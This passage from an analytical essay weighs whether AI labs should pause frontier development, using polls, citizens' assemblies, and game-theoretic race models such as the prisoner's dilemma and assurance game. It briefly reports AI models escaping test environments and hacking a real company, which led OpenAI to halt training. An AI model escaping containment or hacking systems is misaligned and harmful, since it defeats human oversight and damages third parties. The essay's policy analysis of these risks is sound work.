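Online video creators, including Mark Rober and the makers of the science channel Kurzgesagt, are leading a campaign to build public demand for an international agreement to slow AI. On the campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, supporters sign a short statement that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

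The campaigners want the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together. Governments would track the specialised chips that labs use to train frontier models, and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. The campaign also backs the two tests in the Statement on Superintelligence.

Its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, counting people once for each channel they follow. If even a small share of them signed, politicians would probably notice. But a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thinks about AGI. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos because of misinformation. A lab that had promised to stop if people judged AGI too dangerous could fairly ask how many signers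 had made that judgement.

People in China can sign too, but the organisers' delivery plans do not include Beijing, whose agreement the treaty would need.

### The United Nations and citizens' assemblies

The United Nations is the nearest thing to a body that speaks for humanity. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act on AI around the time Sanders unveiled his bill.

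A UN General Assembly vote that AGI was too dangerous would probably come closest to the wording of Altman's reported promise. But governments would cast the votes, and India would have one vote, the same as Nauru, which has about 12,000 people. The resolution would also not legally bind a company. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China, which have the leading labs, could each veto any measure against those labs.

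A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence and make recommendations. It avoids many of the problems with polls because members have time to compare a pause with other policies and can ask their own questions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

A global assembly is possible on a small scale. In 2021 organisers drew 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change. Each of them stood for nearly 80 million others, so a few unusual members could have changed the outcome. Whoever runs such an assembly also chooses the experts who brief it. A lab could pay for an assembly on AGI and have an answer within months, but critics would reasonably suspect that the lab had picked the experts to suit itself, and no assembly has the power to stop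 a lab.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, American respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. National regulators came a close second, and the companies building it came fourth. But this preference seems shallow, since a Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

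### What happens when opinion is divided

None of these judges has delivered a clear verdict, so it matters a great deal whether labs meanwhile continue until enough people object or wait until enough people approve.

Bryson Gillette's survey also covered "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI and was defined as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. About 57% of respondents thought nobody should develop it, or that developers should first show they could control it. 17% were content for development to go ahead under current conditions, and the rest were in between or unsure.

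Suppose a lab agrees to follow public opinion whenever 60% of people are on one side. The same poll could then lead to opposite decisions, depending on the lab's default. If the lab proceeds unless 60% object, it can build expert-level AI, because only 57% object. If it stops unless 60% approve, it can't, because only 17% approve.

The default would matter less for superhuman AI, because 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, so the lab would have to stop under either rule. The default decides the outcome when opinion is split, as it is on AGI.

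"We'd respect that" lets OpenAI proceed unless it is forbidden to, so it can keep working while people argue over who speaks for humanity. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, labs would instead have to wait for permission, and the Sanders bill would require the same for deployment. Delay would then cost the labs money, which would give them a reason to help settle the argument quickly.

A company can usually release new software without a regulator's approval, but it needs approval to sell a new medicine. The AI Policy Institute found that 68% of likely American voters preferred a formal review for AI like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a light touch.

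Under a "stop unless approved" rule, whoever gives the approval can block a safe and useful system by doing nothing, and few of the people who would have benefited will ever know. This serious drawback is much easier to justify for a system that might escape human control than for one that might give bad tax advice. A pledge could therefore apply the rule only above a set level of danger.

### When a promise to obey adds something

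A lab already has to obey the law, so a promise to obey adds something only when the public has reached a judgement that no law enforces. The United States was in roughly that position on the speed of AI in autumn 2026. Most people wanted slower development, and the accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

There may be no law only because lawmakers are slow. Berkowitz reported that in September members of Congress were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that it could do something about AI. A lab that stopped during such a delay would be doing early what the law might soon require.

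But lawmakers may also have considered a pause and voted it down. A lab that then stopped because of the polls would be setting aside the elected government's judgement. It would be free to do so, since no law requires a company to build AGI, but it would have a weaker claim to be obeying the public.

A promise could also cover what a lab does while lawmakers are deciding. Altman's three words leave open whether OpenAI could lobby against a law that would carry out the public's judgement. A company could spend heavily to defeat such a law and then say it would have respected the public's decision, in which case the promise would have constrained it very little.

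Dave Karpf prefers laws to promises. In his reply to Amodei's September essay, he argues that it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. The company was preparing to list its shares while its chief executive warned of disaster, which Karpf takes as a sign that commercial ambition comes first.

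Karpf's most practical argument is about the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside labs. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, he says, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. He would prefer tougher enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more.

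Karpf's criticism applies most directly to promises in which the lab is its own judge, such as those in Anthropic's policy. It applies less to a promise to accept the verdict of an outside judge that the lab doesn't choose. Even that promise could do harm if lawmakers took it as a reason not to legislate.

However, his solution needs a government willing to act, and Trump has resisted regulation. Until that changes, the labs will set the pace, whether or not they should. Saying that someone else should decide doesn't settle how fast the labs should go in the meantime.

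### Why a lab should obey

The main argument for obeying is that people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Someone who thinks skydiving is too dangerous can stay on the ground, but nobody can opt out of an AI that escapes human control. Most people at risk also own no shares in the labs, so they will not receive the profits meant to justify the risk.

Companies impose some risks on strangers without asking. Airlines, for example, aren't expected to get residents' consent before flying over their houses, because the risk to any one household is tiny and governments have set rules for it. AI is different because people who build it describe the risk as enormous.

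Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Common Dreams reports that he puts the chance of this in the next decade above 10% but considers the risk from present models low. An Associated Press report in Fortune says that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path in a statement supporting the Sanders bill.

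These are personal estimates, and worried employees are probably more likely to speak out than calm ones. Still, a lab can't easily dismiss the public as ignorant for fearing that AI might kill everyone, because some of the labs' own experts have publicly said that it might.

In its 2023 statement on AGI, OpenAI also wrote that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity" and called for public consultation on major decisions, which presumably include whether to continue building AGI. The consultation would be pointless if OpenAI ignored the public's answer.

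A promise to obey creates a further duty, because other people may rely on it. A senator who believes that OpenAI will stop when asked may decide that a law is unnecessary. A researcher who believes the same may take a job there. If OpenAI then refused to stop, both would have reason to feel cheated, even if they had no case in court.

### Why a lab might refuse

A pause delays whatever good AGI would do. OpenAI said in 2023 that the potential benefits were so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. If AGI would save a million lives a year, a five-year pause would lead to five million more deaths, and the people who died would not have agreed to that either.

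OpenAI's position is easier to defend as an objection to a permanent ban than to a pause, because a society that can't stop forever might still manage to stop for five years. The public is also supposed to decide whether stopping would be desirable. OpenAI wrote that humanity should determine its own future, but in the same document it ruled out one of the futures humanity might choose, and it did not explain what it would do if humanity chose that future.

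Many supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence reply that people can have the benefits of AI without the danger. They want AI tools for particular problems in medicine, energy and education, and see no need for machines that outperform humans at everything. If this approach worked, a pause would mean giving up much less, but nobody knows how many of the hoped-for cures narrow tools could deliver.

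OpenAI also argued that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a long pause would delay some of the research that might make it safe to resume. The objection is weaker if labs can keep studying their existing models, which a pause, as usually defined, allows.

Majorities can also be wrong, particularly about a technology that few people understand. Only 24% of Bryson Gillette's respondents scored well on questions about what AI can already do. But 79% of these high scorers thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Teaching the public more about AI might make it more hostile to AGI.

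People who work in AI, by contrast, were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. They may see something other people miss, but their salaries also depend on the work continuing.

If the public stops AGI and later changes its mind, the labs can start again, although that will be too late for people who died waiting for a cure. If a lab carries on and AGI kills everyone, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. This difference is a reason to obey a mistaken majority for a few years, but a much weaker reason to obey one forever.

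Duties to investors are less of an obstacle to pausing than they may seem. American courts generally give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for the business, and almost any business benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A lab can protect itself further by telling investors about its pledge before they buy shares.

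In practice, however, directors who halted the company's main work would probably face lawsuits and a collapsing share price, and might lose their jobs. Altman seems to recognise this. According to Berkowitz, he said in September that OpenAI would be better off doing its safety work as a private company.

Rivals in countries where the public has little say are a harder problem. An American majority can't make the Chinese government stop, and critics such as David Sacks argue that slowing down would let adversaries who don't share these concerns catch up. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, about 8 in 10 American voters favoured developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

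Those voters were choosing between careful and rapid development, and a full stop would give rivals more time to catch up than careful development would. The voters could also accept the danger of falling behind only for themselves, not for people in other countries. If American labs stopped and a careless lab elsewhere built AGI first, the whole world would bear the risk that Americans had voted to avoid.

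## Why make the promise depend on what rivals do?

Most of the labs' offers to pause apply only if other labs pause too. That condition can be an excuse for never stopping, but there is also a good argument for it, because a lab that pauses alone takes all the losses from stopping while its rivals may build the dangerous system anyway.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because they avoid much of the danger and neither loses ground. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. These numbers are only illustrative. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

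| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Either way, A does better by racing, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the labs' position in July 2026.

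An unconditional promise doesn't solve A's dilemma. If A promises to pause and keeps its word, B still does best by racing, and A gets 0.

Now suppose each lab must either promise "I pause if you verifiably pause" or refuse to promise anything. If both promise, both can pause and get 3 each. If only one promises, the other races, so the condition fails and each gets 1. A lab therefore gains 2 by promising if its rival also promises, and is no worse off if its rival refuses.

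This assumes that each lab would quickly notice if the other cheated. A lab that cheated would then get its payoff of 4 only until its rival found out and started racing again.

If the checks are good enough, a lab that makes the promise would never have to pause alone, so fear of being left behind can't justify refusing to make it. The lab would need a different reason, such as expecting to win the race or thinking that a joint pause would do more harm than good.

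AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' safety commitments, recommends such promises for any step that would be good if every frontier lab took it but would hurt a lab that took it alone and achieve little. It says a lab should commit to act once it has assurance that the others will, and should explain how it could get that assurance. The labs have mostly not explained this. Favaro and Clark, for instance, made Anthropic's offer depend on a worldwide checking system that nobody has built.

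### If winning alone is also dangerous

The payoff of 4 for racing alone leaves out the risk that the lab loses control of its own AI. If this risk lowers that payoff to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A still does better by racing when B races (1 against 0), but now does better by pausing when B pauses (3 against 2). Each lab does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

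A's choice now depends on the probability, p, that it thinks B will pause. Pausing gives A an average of 3p. Racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Pausing is better when 3p is more than 1 + p, so A should pause if p is above 50%. At 60%, pausing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races even though it would prefer that both labs paused.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always worth 1 more than pausing, so a lab does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to pause. A conditional promise therefore has to take away the chance to race alone. In the assurance game, the promise only has to convince each lab that the other will probably stop, and a believable public statement might be enough.

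Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general form of this calculation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They were writing about investment in safety, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, and a change in any of the four payoffs. In the assurance game above, each of these changes would lower the trust a lab needs from 50% to 33%:

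| Change | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|
| A joint pause becomes more valuable | 3 | 4 |
| Pausing alone becomes less costly | 0 | 0.5 |
| Racing alone becomes less rewarding | 2 | 1 |
| A joint race becomes worse | 1 | 0.5 |

Amodei's case for pacing involves two of these changes. In his September essay, he wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for that research, which makes a joint pause more valuable than it was. He also argued that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If so, a lab that slows down has less to lose if its rival cheats, and pacing requires less trust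 than a full stop.

Askell and colleagues point out that when one lab visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. Repeated dealings also discourage cheating, because a lab that cheats today can expect retaliation later. However, they warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round. If AI systems soon start building their successors, a lab that cheats once might get too far ahead for anyone to retaliate.

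### Which game are the labs in?

The labs' leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. Hassabis has said he would back a pause if everyone joined. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would race even if it knew its rivals were pausing. Hassabis's answer, taken literally, rules this out. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to give the same answer, because it also wants its rivals to stop.

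Labs would race in both games if they had no assurance that the others would pause too, so the failure of the 2023 open letter doesn't settle which game they are in either.

Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors. An outsider might then put the payoff of racing alone at 2, while the lab, sure it can control what it builds, puts it at 4. If every lab is that confident, they will all behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the outsider's figure is right.

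There is one small sign that labs will match each other's commitments. ABC News reports that after Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down.

The greater the danger, the less A needs to trust B for pausing to be the better choice. Suppose one racing lab is as dangerous as two, so both labs lose D from their original payoffs whenever at least one races. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 − D by racing, so pausing is better once D is more than 1. The trust A needs is then 1/D, which is 50% when D is 2 and only 10% when D is 10.

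But if A is certain that B will race, the size of D makes no difference. A suffers the loss whatever it does, and racing still leaves it 1 better off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the players race to AGI however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much by being first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), however, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The simple game suggests that fear of catastrophe can stop a race only if each side thinks the other might stop.

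Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found room for both outcomes. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The result depends on how high that risk is:

- at low risk, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing;
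- at intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm does what it expects of the other;
- at high risk, pacing is still stable but a permanent all-out race is not.

The boundaries between these ranges depend on how fast safety research moves. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half a firm's top speed. The intermediate range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale of risk. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of top speed, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.2, so pacing would become stable at a much lower level of danger.

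A firm may race in the intermediate range even when it has little to gain. In another example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That difference is enough to make it race, although both firms would do better if they paced together.

Nobody knows where the real labs fall on this scale. The firms in the model care only about profit, so executives who care about the rest of humanity should find pacing easier. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

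*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less hopeful. It models three labs going from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. But as in a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would gain by going faster than the rule allowed, because it counts only its own share of the damage and speed improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

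Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an existing scenario. He also set the strength of competition so that his labs would put half their computing power into research. His figures therefore show how a race could become this dangerous, but they are not a forecast.

These models differ partly in whether the labs can react to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so a lab that speeds up keeps its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other and can respond, so if one speeds up, its rival may stop holding back. A conditional promise lets a lab announce in advance how it will respond.

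If the danger is as great as the labs' leaders say, the labs' situation is probably closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they stop depends on how much they trust each other to do the same.

### Close rivals and bitter ones

Real labs differ in ability, and some would hate to lose to a particular rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both factors in one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

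A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

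With μ at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With half the enmity, two teams both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Hostility between labs is therefore a safety problem in itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and might then agree to take more precautions than they otherwise could while racing.

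Their most surprising result was that information makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival can't take many precautions without risking its lead. This seems to be a problem for conditional promises, which require labs to know what their rivals are doing.

A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Labs could avoid some of this danger by choosing what to reveal. To check a pause, a rival needs to know whether a lab is training a new model, but not how good its existing models are.

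### Promises with a penalty

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot make promises to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds that possibility. In its model, two developers race for a prize, and each can take precautions or skip them. Skipping them is cheaper and, in the main example, makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that wins without precautions may lose everything it has gained.

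At that speed, self-interest and the common good conflict when a reckless winner's risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, both developers do better on average by taking the risk. Above it, even selfish developers choose safety.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe, and simulated a population of developers that copy successful strategies. One strategy closely resembles a conditional pause commitment. A developer that follows it promises to be safe and keeps its promise if the other developer promises too, but skips precautions if the other refuses. It also punishes a partner that promises and then cheats. This strategy became the most common in the lower part of the range where self-interest and the common good conflict.

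It worked best when a developer could slow a cheat much more than it slowed itself, for example by 1 unit while losing 0.3 units of its own speed. When punishment slowed both equally, some developers started making promises they didn't intend to keep. Real labs have no direct way to slow a rival that cheats. They can start racing again, but that brings back the danger they had agreed to avoid.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

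Players' choices depended most on their opponent's last move. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and also when they were falling behind. They took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

This suggests that people in a race already act conditionally, and that warning them about the danger may do less than showing that their rival has slowed down. But the evidence is limited. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Each player's recklessness also endangered only that player, as it does for the developers in Han and colleagues' model, so a lab whose rival could kill everyone might behave differently.

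### Someone has to set a date

Suppose five labs each promise, "I will pause if all the others do." They would keep their word if all five paused, but they would also keep it if none did. The promises therefore make a joint pause possible but don't trigger one.

Each lab also has a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, it prefers to stop second, once it has confirmation. If both firms wait, the danger keeps growing even though both want to stop.

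Trust also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. When the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. When it is weak, two rational firms will almost certainly not race forever.

The labs can solve the problem of who goes first by setting a date for the pause and making it depend on signatures. Each lab could promise to halt training on 1 March if all five have signed by 1 February, so that none has to wait for another to stop. A government or a standards body could propose the date, so that no lab looks too eager. None of the offers from Hassabis, Anthropic or OpenAI includes a date.

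### All five labs or only four?

A promise that requires every lab to join is also fragile. If five labs are each 90% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least four comply is 92%. With ten labs, the chance that all comply falls to 35%. Hassabis's condition, that every company and country must join, would cover far more than ten parties.

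Real decisions would not be independent. A lab that saw a rival wavering might waver too, and a lab under public pressure might comply because the others had. But under a unanimity rule, any one lab can still prevent the pause.

A rule that needs only four of the five labs would make a pause much more likely, but it would also bring back the temptation to race alone. Suppose four labs have signed and will pause whatever the fifth does. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the fifth lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by joining, so it stays out. Every lab would therefore prefer to let the other four sign. Under a unanimity rule, a lab that refused would cancel the pause and get only 1, so it would have a strong reason to join.

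If racing alone is worth only 2, as in the assurance game, the fifth lab does better by joining, so the four-lab rule works well. Labs that believe their own warnings about the danger should therefore be willing to pause without unanimous agreement.

It also matters which lab stays out. The most dangerous work would continue if the leading lab didn't pause, whereas the others might be able to pause safely for months while the fifth-best lab catches up. A sensible pledge might require four of the five labs to take part, including the two with the most computing power, and let them resume if the missing lab gets close to overtaking them.

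### A walkout by employees

Researchers face a similar problem to their employers. A researcher who stops work alone gives up a salary and barely slows the lab, which can assign someone else. Under a 2026 proposal, researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier labs made the same pledge. The proposal leaves the number of months open and starts with a survey to find out what conditions researchers would accept.

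The promise would ideally cover staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. Unlike the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, they would be promising to do something themselves.

The pledge needs only enough signers, not everyone, so one person can't block it by refusing. But a researcher who expects plenty of others to walk out can stay at work and keep getting paid, just as a fifth lab could keep racing.

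A website would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs. This would help protect signers but weaken the assurance that makes a conditional promise attractive. A researcher at Google who saw totals of 27, 98 and 125 couldn't tell whether OpenAI's staff were ready to stop. Someone the signers trusted would have to see the names and confirm that enough people had signed at every important lab.

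That person would also have to check that signers worked where they said they did, and there may be no way to do this without some risk of exposing them. Employers could fire signers who were exposed, and a foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also face trouble with the government.

The proposal's author argues that even a failed pledge would be informative. If few researchers signed, that would be evidence that the industry can't regulate itself and would strengthen the case for government action. But a low number of signatures might show only that people were afraid of losing their jobs or visas.

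A walkout would also need to reach beyond the most safety-minded labs. One critic estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need researchers at companies such as xAI to join. The critic also doubted that a walkout would stop progress if computing power and data matter more than researchers. The author accepts that time may be running out for a walkout to work, because it will slow a lab less as AI systems become able to do more of the research.

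## What does a lab achieve by stopping alone?

A lab that stops alone can make its own work safer, but it can delay more dangerous AI only by roughly its lead over the nearest rival, so a lab with no lead delays nothing. The value of pausing alone therefore depends on which danger the lab is worried about. A lab can address dangers from its own systems without anyone else's help. OpenAI, for example, stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its own agents had got out of their test environments.

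### Anthropic's case against

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose influence. A lab two generations behind can't study the newest dangers in its own models, and lawmakers and rivals have less reason to listen to it.

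Favaro and Clark made a similar argument in June. According to Quartz (2026), they said that a pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation needed now. Coinlive paraphrases them as saying that everyone might end up less safe if less cautious developers caught up.

Anthropic's case against stopping alone depends on how much more dangerous rivals become when a careful lab stops. Suppose a careful lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careless lab has a 15% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 19%. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 15%. But the careless lab may gain the other's customers and staff and move faster. If that raises its risk to 20%, stopping has made a catastrophe slightly more likely. Nobody has measured how much a careful lab's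 exit increases the risk from its rivals.

One of two further reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the new policy is that a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers. According to the report, the necessary standard is "currently not possible" and meeting it will probably take help from the national security agencies. A lab that promised to stop until it met that standard might never restart, since no government has to help it.

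The other reason is that tests for danger have given ambiguous results. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, because a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic concluded that it could take precautions itself on such evidence but had a weak case for asking anyone else to. A lab that paused on the same evidence would have trouble persuading its rivals that they should too.

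Those rivals also have a lot to lose. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to the story of AI's growth. One sceptic told Scientific American in June that "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk endorsed pacing three months later, but he did not have to give anything up to do so.

### How far ahead of China?

Amodei applies the argument to countries. In the part of his September essay that Berkowitz quotes, he warns that American labs would create a serious security risk if they gave up more than their lead over China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he raised the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and called it "absolutely correct".

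Estimates of America's lead over China vary, partly because people measure different things. Kyle Chan, comparing finished models, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best lagged America's "by several months or more". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from computing power instead. It says the United States has ten times as much as China, and converts that into a lead of one to two years. Amodei has reportedly predicted that China would match Mythos, the powerful model Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026, within 12 months. The report comes from gentic.news, a weak source, but the figure falls between the other two.

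The gap between finished models is the better guide for this purpose because it already includes whatever Chinese labs gain from clever methods and from copying. Chan estimates that American labs could slow down together for perhaps half a year before a Chinese lab caught up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, which is longer than that lead would allow.

The lead could grow, however. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also described a scenario in which the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, giving it a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough for Amodei's plan. The measures would also handicap Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest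 in them.

Copying might let American labs pause for longer than their lead suggests. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. A Chinese lab can't copy a model that no American lab has released. If Chinese labs rely heavily on copying, they would slow down when American labs did, and the lead might survive a fairly long pause. *America First*, an essay on Substack, makes this argument and admits that it is speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models, which would help settle the question.

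Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government. If he is right, the United States has less to fear from a slowdown, though China's labs may be more ambitious than its officials. A Lawfare article by legal scholars rejects the idea that America must win the AI race at all costs.

Amodei's limit applies to American labs that slow down together. A lab that stops alone has to measure its lead over its nearest rival anywhere, which is probably another American company.

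### Why stop anyway?

A lone pause could show that a lab believes its own warnings. When a company says its product could end in catastrophe, outsiders have to guess whether it is sincere, and Scientific American reported that some sceptics saw Anthropic's June essay as business strategy. A pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay because it would cost the lab money.

A pause is stronger evidence of a lab's sincerity when the lab gives up more by pausing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab believes what it says. Suppose also that a sincere lab in its position would pause 60% of the time, and an insincere one 10% of the time. If the lab pauses, the official should raise that 30% estimate to 72%. But if the pause is so short, and the lab loses so little by it, that an insincere lab would pause 40% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 39%.

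A lone pause might also put pressure on rivals and governments, and there is some precedent for this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators came within days. But all of these steps were easy to copy because they let a lab keep training. A rival that copied a pause would have to give up progress, and governments have so far been slow to demand that of anyone.

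Time for safety work is a more dependable benefit, since the lab gets it even if nobody else pauses. A paused lab can use its staff and computing power to study the models it already has, which is the research Amodei wants to make time for.

The last argument is that a lab has a moral duty to refuse work it thinks might kill a large number of people, whatever others do. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse in most of life. A chemist who refuses to make nerve gas does the right thing even if a colleague takes the job. OpenAI has come close to this view. In its September appeal for a slower race, described in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), it said that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

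The chemist's refusal doesn't make the gas any deadlier, though. If Anthropic is right that the race becomes more dangerous when careful labs leave it, a lab that refuses to take part avoids direct responsibility for any harm AGI does but exposes everyone else to more risk. Whether Anthropic is right matters to people who judge the choice by its results, but not to those who think it is simply wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

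### David Sacks's dare

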